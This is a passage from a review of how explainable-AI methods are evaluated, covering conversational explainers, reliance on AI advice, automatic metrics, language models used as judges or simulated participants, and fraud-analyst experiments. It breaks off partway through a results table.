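Dylan Slack and colleagues published an early system of this kind, TalkToModel, in 2023. It turned a typed question into an operation on the model, such as computing which features mattered most, and gave the result in sentences. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that most participants in the original study preferred TalkToModel and performed better with it. But the system relied on a grammar written for each dataset and often misinterpreted follow-up questions. In one exchange, a user asked what would happen if a patient's glucose was 50, and then "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel changed the patient's body mass index to 105 instead of the glucose, and predicted diabetes.

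That example comes from *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the part of TalkToModel that interprets questions and words the replies. The replacement, SimXAI, is a single language model that decides which explanation tool to call. The predictive model and the explanation methods stayed the same. Thirty lay participants used both versions in random order. With each version, they answered nine multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes.

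| Measure | TalkToModel | SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Chat turns per participant | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Correct answers from all participants | 138 | 227 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |

Nguyen and colleagues give 59.0% and 92.1% as their main result. Both scores are higher because they leave out the questions people could not answer, much as the invented trial counted only satisfied people. This barely affects the comparison, because participants gave up on 24 questions with each version and SimXAI is far ahead whether or not those questions are counted.

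The ratio in the last row fell by about half, mostly because people got 64% more answers right. The conversations themselves became only about a fifth shorter. Few turns are a good sign when someone is looking up a fact, but they are harder to interpret when someone is trying to learn, because a person who stops early may have understood or given up.

Participants answered with the chatbot open, and many questions required only a single fact, such as the highest recorded value of a feature or the model's prediction for one patient. The trial is therefore strong evidence that SimXAI helps people find information, but weak evidence that they understood the model better.

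The trial nearly isolates the effect of the conversation because both versions used the same explanation tools, but people did not receive the same content from them. The user who asked about a glucose level of 105 got an answer about body mass index from one version and the correct prediction from the other. Much of SimXAI's advantage may therefore come from fetching the right result rather than explaining it better.

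*Explanation Navigator* tested whether a conversation could correct people who had misread an explanation. In interviews, nine people with no machine learning training looked at three explanations of one applicant's credit score. One was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) chart, which shows how the predicted score would change as one feature varies. All nine tried to rank the features' importance from the shape of the curves, although the chart does not show how much each feature contributed to the current score.

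Seeing more explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes. One participant ranked the features from the ICE chart, saw that a SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the ranking method was right. An ordinary chatbot, which answered each question by fetching a suitable explanation, often failed to correct the misreading because it never told people why they could not answer their question from the first chart.

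The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first tells people what the chart cannot show, then gives them an explanation that can answer the question. They compared it with a chatbot that only points out the chart's limits, and with the chart alone. In the test, participants saw new applicants and could no longer use the chatbot. The chart could not answer six of the ten questions, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose it.

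| Support before the test | SHAP chart | ICE chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that points out limits and adds an explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People's accuracy also rose on the questions that the chart did answer, from 67.6% with the SHAP chart alone to 80.4% with the full chatbot. They therefore didn't improve just by learning to choose "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered their accuracy on those questions. Conversation can improve people's understanding at least long enough for them to take a test without the chatbot.

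The trial does not show how much of the gain came from conversation. It had no group with an ordinary chatbot, and people who saw only the chart spent about 10 minutes on the study, while the chatbot groups spent about 16. The two chatbot groups are easier to compare because they spent similar amounts of time and asked about as many questions. But the group that did better also saw extra explanations, which could account for its advantage.

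Ratings would have led to a different conclusion, because an honest account of an explanation's limits can make the explanation seem worse. People whose chatbot only pointed out the SHAP chart's limits rated the chart as less detailed than people who saw it alone did, even though they were better at recognising what it could not show.

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) tested a much narrower kind of interaction. The robot inspects computer drive cases with a human partner and explains how two past runs of the task differed, for example in time and number of steps. The team recorded 18 runs, which gave 153 pairs to compare. A language model wrote an explanation for each pair, then revised it in response to a request for a shorter version, the only kind of request tested.

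The most detailed explanations shrank from an average of 121 words to 61, and a standard readability score barely changed. To check whether the meaning survived, the team compared the words in the explanation with those in the robot's original record. This similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is best. But the measure ignores word order, so a text that swapped the faster run with the slower one could get the same score. The results show that the system can shorten an explanation on request, but the team did not test whether anyone understood the shorter version.

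### More trust without better decisions

Liu and colleagues compared interactive explanations with static ones, which highlighted important features. In two of their three tasks, participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. In the third, they guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each task had 1,296 participants. Interactive explanations did not improve performance, but in both reoffending tasks, participants found the AI's help more useful when the explanations were interactive.

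The team then asked participants in the reoffending tasks which features they considered important. People with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and race and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce biases people already have. This may be because people who choose what to explore can keep returning to the features they already suspect.

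In *Beyond XAI*, Pi (2023) contrasts these mixed results with an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, in which interactive visual explanations helped people better understand an algorithm's decisions. Pi sees such differences as a sign that simple experiments miss much of what matters in real settings. The two findings are also compatible, since people can understand a model better without making better decisions.

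He and colleagues tested reliance directly with 306 people, each of whom judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. One group saw no explanations. Others could explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chatbot with fixed menus, or a chatbot powered by GPT-4 that accepted free text. A further group used a menu chatbot that drew attention to the features people had relied on, and had similar results to the group using the ordinary menu chatbot.

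| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, and the differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. Every group did worse on average than the AI alone, which was right on 70% of the applications.

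The dashboard produced nearly as much extra agreement as the chatbots, so most of it did not come from conversation. The GPT-4 chatbot seems to have made people too trusting, because its users gave up correct answers significantly more often than dashboard users did. This result needs confirmation, since He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study.

In their abstract, He and colleagues write that the chatbot produced a better understanding than the dashboard, but their own analysis found no significant difference. When participants named the three features that mattered most to their own decisions, the choices of GPT-4 chatbot users matched the SHAP ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. This is a doubtful measure of understanding, because someone could know exactly what the model relied on and choose to weigh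 other things. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that conversational explanations improve understanding.

### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers can test people before and after the dialogue, with different questions each time, to measure how much each person learned. In a large randomised trial, the groups should start roughly equal, so the first test is not essential, but it shows whether the people who gained knew little or a lot beforehand. But people also learn from the first test what to look for. Researchers can measure this effect by giving the first test to only half of the participants, though this requires more people. They also need two equally hard sets of questions, or they can swap the order of the sets for half of the group.

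Another remedy is to randomise the dialogue policy, the rule the explainer uses to decide what to do next. Participants still have different conversations, but researchers can compare everyone assigned to one policy with everyone assigned to the other. *Explanation Navigator* did this with its two chatbots. Each extra policy needs another group of people, and the result applies to the policy as a whole, not to any single explanation. If a language model carries out the policy, researchers also have to use the same version of the model throughout the trial.

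Researchers can separate the effect of a dialogue's content from the effect of taking part by replaying one person's dialogue to another, who sees the same questions and answers but cannot ask anything. In the invented trial, 61 of 100 people passed after a live dialogue. If the same number passed after reading replays, taking part would have added nothing. If only 50 passed, taking part might have helped, but the replays might also have answered questions that the second group did not have. A replay is a fair test of the content only when people tend to need the same information. Using replays also doubles the number of participants.

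Recruiting new participants for every round keeps designers from mistaking the effects of practice for improvements in the explainer. But a lender with 20 loan officers would run out after two rounds of ten. It could use members of the public to find confusing wording in the early rounds and save the officers for the final test, but the designers would then learn late about problems that only officers notice. Testing new participants also cannot show how people use an explainer after months of practice, so a study of long-term use has to follow the same people and compare them with a similar group that uses a fixed explanation.

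Delayed tests show whether people remember what they learned, but some participants will not come back. If the people who were never satisfied are more likely to drop out, their absence will again inflate the pass rate. Suppose all 70 satisfied people in the invented trial take a second test a month later, but only 15 of the other 30 do, and both groups pass at the same rates as before. The pass rate rises from 61% to 65%, although nobody has learned anything more. Researchers can pay people to return, and they can report how the result would change if everyone who dropped out had failed.

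## Whether automatic scores or language models can stand in for people

Trials with people are slow, and trials of dialogues need more participants than trials of fixed explanations. If a computed score or a simulated explainee could predict the results of these trials, researchers could agree on a common protocol quick enough to run on every new explanation method. A substitute might predict people's opinions of an explanation or how well they do a task after reading it, and the evidence differs for the two.

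### Seven metrics against people's ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven common metrics with ratings from 167 people. The 85 counterfactuals came from three public datasets, on whether a mushroom is edible (30), how obese a person is (30) and whether a patient has heart disease (25). Participants saw a table with the original case beside the changed one. About 24 people rated each explanation on five questions, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Answers to the five questions tended to correlate, so the team averaged them into one quality score.

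| Metric | What it computes | Usually preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Low |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes | Low |
| Closeness | Average distance to the five most similar training cases | Low |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another | High |
| Oracle score | Product of the probabilities that two different models give to the new outcome | High |
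| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class | High |
| Completeness | Share of the five largest SHAP values (by size) that belongs to changed features | High |

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with overall quality (r = 0.307), which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all smaller than 0.1.

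The correlations also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, metrics including sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with satisfaction, sufficient detail and overall quality (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity instead correlated positively with several ratings, as did the trust score and completeness (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlations were significant.

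It is unclear which explanations people preferred, because the rating scale ran from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No") and Liedeker and colleagues do not report reversing the numbers. The question about whether explanations were understandable had the lowest average of the five, at 1.87. The published averages appear to use the original scale, since that would make understandability the best-rated quality, which is plausible for a table with the changes highlighted, while a reversed scale would make it the worst. If the correlations use the same numbers, explanations with higher trust scores received worse ratings, and people preferred mushroom explanations with more and larger changes. Liedeker and colleagues conclude the opposite about the mushrooms. Whichever way the scale runs, their main finding holds that the relationships between automatic scores and people's ratings are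 weak and inconsistent.

Since each metric failed alone, the team tested whether several together could predict people's ratings, trying all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model. They tested each model on explanations left out of the fitting and measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. Average R² was negative for all five kinds of model, ranging from −0.47 for random forests to −1.87 for XGBoost. The team examined one case in detail, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best combination there used three metrics and reached 0.33, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

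Liedeker and colleagues infer from this decline that the metrics do not complement one another. This inference is weak because each model was trained on only 20 to 24 explanations, and with so little data, extra predictors tend to make a model fit noise. The 0.33 may also be partly luck, since it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations.

Within each dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or more, or a seven-metric combination with an R² of 0.40 or more. Detecting an R² of 0.15 would have required about 89 explanations per dataset. The study could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it would probably have detected a metric good enough to replace the raters.

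The study's design made it harder for the metrics to succeed, though. All the counterfactuals came from one generation method, and their average quality scores barely differed (the standard deviation was 0.22 on the four-point scale). Raters also agreed only modestly with each other, and even a perfect metric cannot correlate strongly with noisy ratings. Testing the metrics on a mixture of good and deliberately bad explanations would have been fairer.

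### A language model as judge

Researchers can also use a language model, called an LLM judge, to rate explanations in place of a person. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. Each prompt assigned it one of four roles (machine learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user), described the prediction and gave the explanation. GPT-5.4 then scored the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness, with a one-sentence reason for each. The study produced 17,252 such records for five explanation methods.

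To check the judge, the team asked 48 people to rate six explanations of a single case, a prediction of whether a telecoms customer would leave. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations, each scored on eight dimensions. Across the resulting 32 pairs of average scores, the Spearman correlation between the people's and the judge's scores, which compares rankings, was 0.693.

Much of that agreement may come from differences between the dimensions rather than between the explanations. Across all the text-only records, GPT-5.4's scores averaged 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also generally score explanations higher on clarity than on actionability, a judge that gave every explanation those same two scores would match this pattern without telling a good explanation from a bad one.

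To choose between explanations, a researcher needs the judge's rankings to match people's within each dimension. The correlation was 1.0 for simplicity and transparency, 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.389 for clarity and −0.894 for actionability, where the judge nearly reversed people's order. But each correlation is based on only four explanations. Two unrelated rankings of four items, without ties, have a one-in-three chance of a correlation of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8.

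GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower as an end user than as a developer. That difference seems reasonable, but the comparison with people averaged the four roles together, so it cannot show whether real managers or developers would give the ratings that GPT-5.4 gave in those roles.

GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings need particular caution because it could not run the model being explained. For SHAP and LIME explanations, the ratings barely correlated with a deletion test (−0.127) but correlated strongly with three measures of stability (0.66 to 0.75). GPT-5.4 could not have measured stability either, since it received one explanation at a time. As Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation with stability may partly reflect a general difference between the two methods, since SHAP was more stable and GPT-5.4 rated it 2.23 points higher for faithfulness. The prompts named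 the method, so GPT-5.4 may have responded partly to SHAP's reputation. Researchers could test this by swapping the names without changing the explanations.

The ratings also depend on which model gives them. When the team repeated the text-only prompts with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4, the faithfulness ratings from these two models and GPT-5.4 agreed moderately to strongly (0.42 to 0.71). For overall interpretability, the ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude agreed fairly well (0.67), but those from Claude and Mistral did not agree at all (−0.015). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using such ratings for large-scale screening alongside human studies, not in place of them.

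### Why predicting ratings is not enough

Even a judge that perfectly predicted people's ratings might not identify which explanations help people. In the Social Security trial, people were about equally satisfied with the informative and empty explanations but chose more accurately after the informative ones, so a perfect predictor of satisfaction would have scored the two kinds about the same.

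A chain of moderate correlations does not solve the problem. If a judge's scores have a correlation of a with people's ratings, and those ratings have a correlation of b with performance, the correlation between the judge's scores and performance can lie anywhere in this range:

ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the range is −0.37 to 0.93. The judge could therefore predict performance very well or be misleading, and only comparing its scores with performance can show which.

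### Simulated users who do the task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, made that comparison with a simulated user that does the participants' task. This simulated user, which they call an agent, is an ordinary machine learning model. They give it the same information as a participant, including the explanation, train it on examples with the right answers, and test it on new ones. If the agent does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably contains little useful information for the task.

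They tried three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting whether the model's training data contained a fault. For the first, they used results from an earlier human study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 people, 20 per condition. The table gives the agent's accuracy with the largest amount of data tested. Anchors is a method that explains a prediction with a rule. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and these curves serve as its explanation.

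| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Judge the effect of an increase | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

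Large gaps between methods appeared with both the agent and people. LIME was far ahead on the second task, and SHAP and GAM were far ahead on the third. The reversal also fits the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, since SHAP values need not show which way an output will move.

Small differences in the agent's performance did not predict differences in people's. On the second task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's averages came out in the opposite order, though the differences were not statistically significant. With LIME on the same task, the agent was almost perfect, while people got about three in ten answers wrong. The agent tests whether the necessary information is present, but people may fail to find or use it. Chen and colleagues therefore propose using the method to decide which explanations are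 worth testing on people.

Researchers can use a language model in place of a trial participant without specially training it. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven language models to repeat one human study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The simulations reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but agreement depended on the model and on settings such as its memory of earlier questions.

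*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used the approach at a much larger scale to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal activity using broader ideas instead of single input features. A language model received a text classifier's past decisions, in most versions with explanations, and then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts without explanations. The team ran 24,560 such experiments with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, far less than a single trial with people would cost.

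Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds concepts only by adding up positive parts, ranked first overall. Two other methods ranked below giving no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings. But three language models can agree because they learned from similar text, and Poché and colleagues write that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods the same way.

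In their experiments, explanations made no detectable difference when the classes had their real names, apparently because GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself. If a biography obviously describes a surgeon, a simulator can predict the classifier's answer, "surgeon", without using any information about the classifier. Explanations helped once the team replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". These labels make the simulator depend more on the explanation, but they also make the task less like the one real users face, because users know what the classes mean.

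### How well simulations match five human studies

The broadest comparison so far, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran adapted versions of five published human studies with 14 language models. The average rank correlation was 0.65.

| What people did in the original study | Items ranked | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to judge blood alcohol levels | 3 types of support | 0.71 |
| Classified cases with an AI's advice | 3 types of support | 0.67 |
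| Improved a model's accuracy | 3 types of explanation | 0.57 |
| Said how likely they were to see a film | 6 types of explanation | 0.76 |
| Said how willing they were to act on advice after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The first three figures concern task results, but each is based on a ranking of only three items. Three items have six possible orders, and half of them correlate at 0.5 or more with the correct order. A single correlation of 0.5 is therefore poor evidence, although 13 of the 14 models had a positive correlation on the first task and all 14 did on the second.

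The loan figure shows how consistently the language models preferred plans that required smaller changes. The researchers did not compare the models' ratings of these plans with people's. In the original study, smaller changes correlated only moderately with people's willingness to act, so a language model that preferred smaller changes more consistently than people do would get a higher figure but imitate people less accurately.

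*Beyond Proxy Metrics* also explains when a flawed simulator can still rank explanations correctly. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average results with two explanations, and e₁ and e₂ the simulator's errors for each. The simulator is certain to get the order right if

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

In the blood alcohol study, people got 63.6% right after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. A simulator that overestimated both by 20 points would preserve the order. If it overestimated the counterfactual result by 20 points and the causal one by 23, it would predict 83.6% and 84.4%, and wrongly rank causal explanations first. Simulations should therefore be most reliable for explanations with very different effects, which a small human trial could also tell apart. They should be less reliable for comparing two versions of one method, where they would spare researchers the most human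 testing.

More capable language models did not always simulate people better. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation (0.88), compared with 0.71 for the larger GPT-5. Claude 4.8 Opus matched people's order perfectly on the first two tasks but had a correlation of −0.5 on the third. A second, text version of the advice task left little room for improvement because the language models were already accurate without advice, so the researchers put it in an appendix and left it out of the average.

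With 100 simulated responses, a language model recovered on average 93.4% of the pairwise comparisons in its own full results. This shows how stable the model's ranking is, but a stable ranking can still differ from people's, and running more simulations does not bring it closer.

### Combining simulated and real participants

Behavioural scientists face the same question about simulated participants in general. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways to justify using them. The first is to show that simulated results resemble human ones in one setting, then rely on simulations in a related setting. The second, statistical calibration, uses some human data in every study to correct the simulation's errors.

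When a language model reproduces the results of a published study, the study may have been in its training data, in which case the match is weak evidence of how well the model would predict new studies. A simulation can also produce effects where there are none. Hullman and colleagues cite a project that repeated 156 experiments with language models, which reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If the same happened in explanation research, many useless explanations would pass the test.

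Small errors matter if they differ between the groups being compared. In another study they cite, automatic labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimated effect by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, describe an experiment that resembles a trial of explanations. In it, 522 people rated the accuracy of news headlines, some with an AI's credibility label and some without. The label raised people's ratings slightly, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation. It also raised the ratings of all three language models tested, so checking only the direction of the effect would have made all three look like acceptable substitutes for people. But the label accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in GPT-5.2's ratings, close to the human figure,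 and 16.8% in those of a small Llama model.

Calibration avoids the need to assume that the simulation is accurate. One version estimates an average, such as the share of correct predictions that loan officers make after reading an explanation:

Estimate = H − λ(S₁ − S₂)

H is the result for the real participants, S₁ is the simulated result for those same people, and S₂ is the simulated result for a much larger group drawn from the same population. The researcher sets λ according to how well the simulation predicts people, with zero for a useless simulation. Suppose 100 officers get 60% right, their simulated versions get 70%, and 10,000 other simulated officers get 72%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 − (70 − 72) = 62%. The simulation overestimates accuracy by 10 points, but that error appears in both S₁ and S₂ and cancels out. The remaining difference suggests that these 100 officers were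 slightly worse at the task than the average officer.

Adding simulated responses to human data has helped only a little so far. In a study of moral dilemmas, 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions alone. In two large surveys, the gain was no more than 14%. At that rate, a group of 30 people in a trial of explanations would be as informative as a group of about 34. Calibration also needs enough human data to estimate the simulation's errors, and Hullman and colleagues think a researcher who has that much may be just as happy with the human data alone.

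### Scores that help people find faults

Automatic scores can also help human evaluators decide which explanations to read. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) presents an interface for checking thousands of explanations that a model gives for its answers about images. The interface shows three scores for each explanation: how many of its claims about the image another model confirms, how strongly it favours the chosen answer over the alternatives, and how many relevant things in the image it mentions. Users can filter by any combination of scores and see how the system calculated them.

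Sixteen researchers and practitioners spent ten minutes with this interface and ten with a spreadsheet-style version. They flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems when using the interface and 1.69 when using the spreadsheet, a difference that was only just significant. Nobody independently checked the participants' judgments. Both versions displayed the scores, so the trial supports the interactive display but does not show that evaluators do better with scores than without them.

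Some of the examples show why a person needs to read the explanations as well as the scores. A model asked about a cow and a sheep answered that their relationship was symbiotic, when the right answer was competition. Its explanation got a perfect score for mentioning relevant things because it named both animals. In another case, the model wrongly answered that two solutions had the same concentration of particles, and its explanation got a perfect score for favouring that answer over the alternatives.

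In this role, a misleadingly high score can do more harm than a misleadingly low one, which wastes a few minutes of an evaluator's time. Evaluators who read only the low-scoring explanations will never see the faults in one that scored too high. A protocol that uses scores this way should therefore also have people read a random sample of explanations.

### A test that would settle the question

Most of the comparisons above match simulations to existing human results. Chen and colleagues came closer to a real prediction because they ran new human trials for two of their three tasks. Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants tested predictions on new scenarios.

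In a convincing test, researchers would fix the language model, its version and the prompts, then register the simulator's predictions before recruiting anyone. The predictions would cover how well people do a task with explanation methods and in uses that the simulator's designers have not worked with. Each trial should include a group with no explanation and one with placebo explanations, because a simulator that predicts a benefit from any added text would fail there. The trial should measure performance on the task, such as how often people make correct predictions about new loan applications.

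Suppose the researchers run ten trials with four conditions each and use the simulator to predict the best condition in each trial. Guessing would get six or more right only about 2% of the time. Even a perfect simulator would miss some, because a slightly better condition may lose by chance in a trial with 30 people per group. The researchers could repeat each trial with new participants and see how often the first human result predicts the second. If the simulator predicted new human results about as well as an earlier human trial did, it could replace some trials for those kinds of task. A new version of the language model would have to pass the test again.

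## Whether a result from one test setting holds in another

A simulator can at best predict the result of a trial with people, and that result may depend on the setting. A lender would want to know whether an explanation method that helps crowd workers also helps loan officers, and whether a trial at another bank would give the same result. The argument that an explanation is good only for a particular use is a reason to expect results to differ between settings, but only experiments can show by how much.

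### A proxy task and the real decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the decision it was supposed to represent. Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that classified each plate by whether fat made up at least a given percentage of its nutrients. The AI was correct for 75% of the plates.

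The AI gave two kinds of explanation. An inductive explanation showed four plates of food the AI had classed as similar and left people to work out what they had in common. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake. For example, the similar plates showed that the AI had misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

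In the proxy task, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 workers made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation, which was of one kind for half of the plates and another kind for the other half.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | Ingredients |
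|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy | Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real | Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real | Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

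People who had to predict the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made the decisions themselves preferred explanations that showed ingredients. But the people making decisions were much better at overruling the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates, so a designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the kind of explanation that left more mistakes uncorrected. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

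They suspect that the reversal comes from mental effort. Predicting the AI's decision requires studying the explanation, but someone making their own decision can simply accept the AI's recommendation. People in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people in the real task may have avoided that effort by following the AI. In a further study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, although 8 out of 11 could easily be chance.

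The evidence against the proxy task is stronger for opinions than for performance. Performance with the two kinds of explanation did not differ on the proxy task, nor did it differ significantly overall on the real task. But the proxy task did not reveal the 15-point gap in cases where the AI was wrong.

That gap also means the better explanation may depend on how accurate the AI is. If the percentages in the table are exact, people make more correct decisions overall with similar plates when the AI is wrong more than one time in six, and with ingredients when it is wrong less often. When the AI was right, the 3-point advantage of ingredients was not statistically significant, so the one-in-six threshold is only a rough guide.

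Explanations did help in the real task. People got 46% right without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well, which was still slightly below the 75% the AI would have got on its own.

### The first fraud experiment

Results can also change when the task and the participants stay the same. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who check orders for an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each order's risk, then automatically approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones. The analysts review the uncertain ones.

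The analysts first saw only the data about each order, such as the shipping address and past purchases. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and in the last stage they saw the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which explains models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, coloured red if they made fraud seem more likely and green if they made it seem less likely. The researchers chose the sample so that half of the orders were fraudulent.

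| Information shown | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders blocked | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% ± 5.6 | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% ± 5.8 | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% ± 4.7 | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% ± 4.7 | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% ± 4.7 | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

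The ± figures are approximate 90% margins, calculated from the number of orders. They are probably too narrow because they treat every decision as independent, even though the same three people made all the decisions.

The score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 points, which was significant at the 10% level the researchers had chosen. With the score, the analysts did barely better than if they had approved every order, which would have been right half the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points over the score alone, but this gain was not statistically significant, and accuracy stayed below the level the analysts had reached with only the data.

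### Measuring money instead of mistakes

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, ran a second experiment with the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods. They wanted it to match the analysts' real work more closely, so they restored the true fraud rate of 15% among reviewed orders. They also let the analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, and increased the sample to 500 orders per condition.

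Two new conditions served as placebos. In one, the explanations listed random features from the model's data. In the other, they listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

The main measure was also new. Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but a retailer usually loses more from a missed fraud than from blocking a good order of the same value. Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

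PDR = [Σ (β + δλ)v over good orders blocked + Σ αv over frauds missed] / Σ (1 + λ)v over all good orders

Here v is the value of an order, and λ is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of that value. β is the chance that blocking a good order loses the sale, δ is the chance that it loses the customer's future spending, and α is the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of the order's value.

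Suppose there are nine good orders and one fraudulent one, each worth $100, and λ = 0, β = 0.5 and α = 2. The possible revenue is $900. An analyst who makes only one mistake has an accuracy of 90%, whichever order it is. But blocking a good order loses an expected $50, a PDR of 5.6%, while approving the fraudulent one loses $200, a PDR of 22.2%.

For the experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues used λ = 3, β = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a penalty of three times the order's value for a missed fraud, based on the retailer's data and the analysts' advice. With these weights, missing a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as blocking a good order of the same value. They counted escalated orders as correct, assuming the senior colleague would get them right, but added ten minutes to the time for each one.

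| Information shown | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders blocked | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% ± 3.1 | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% ± 2.8 | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% ± 2.8 | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
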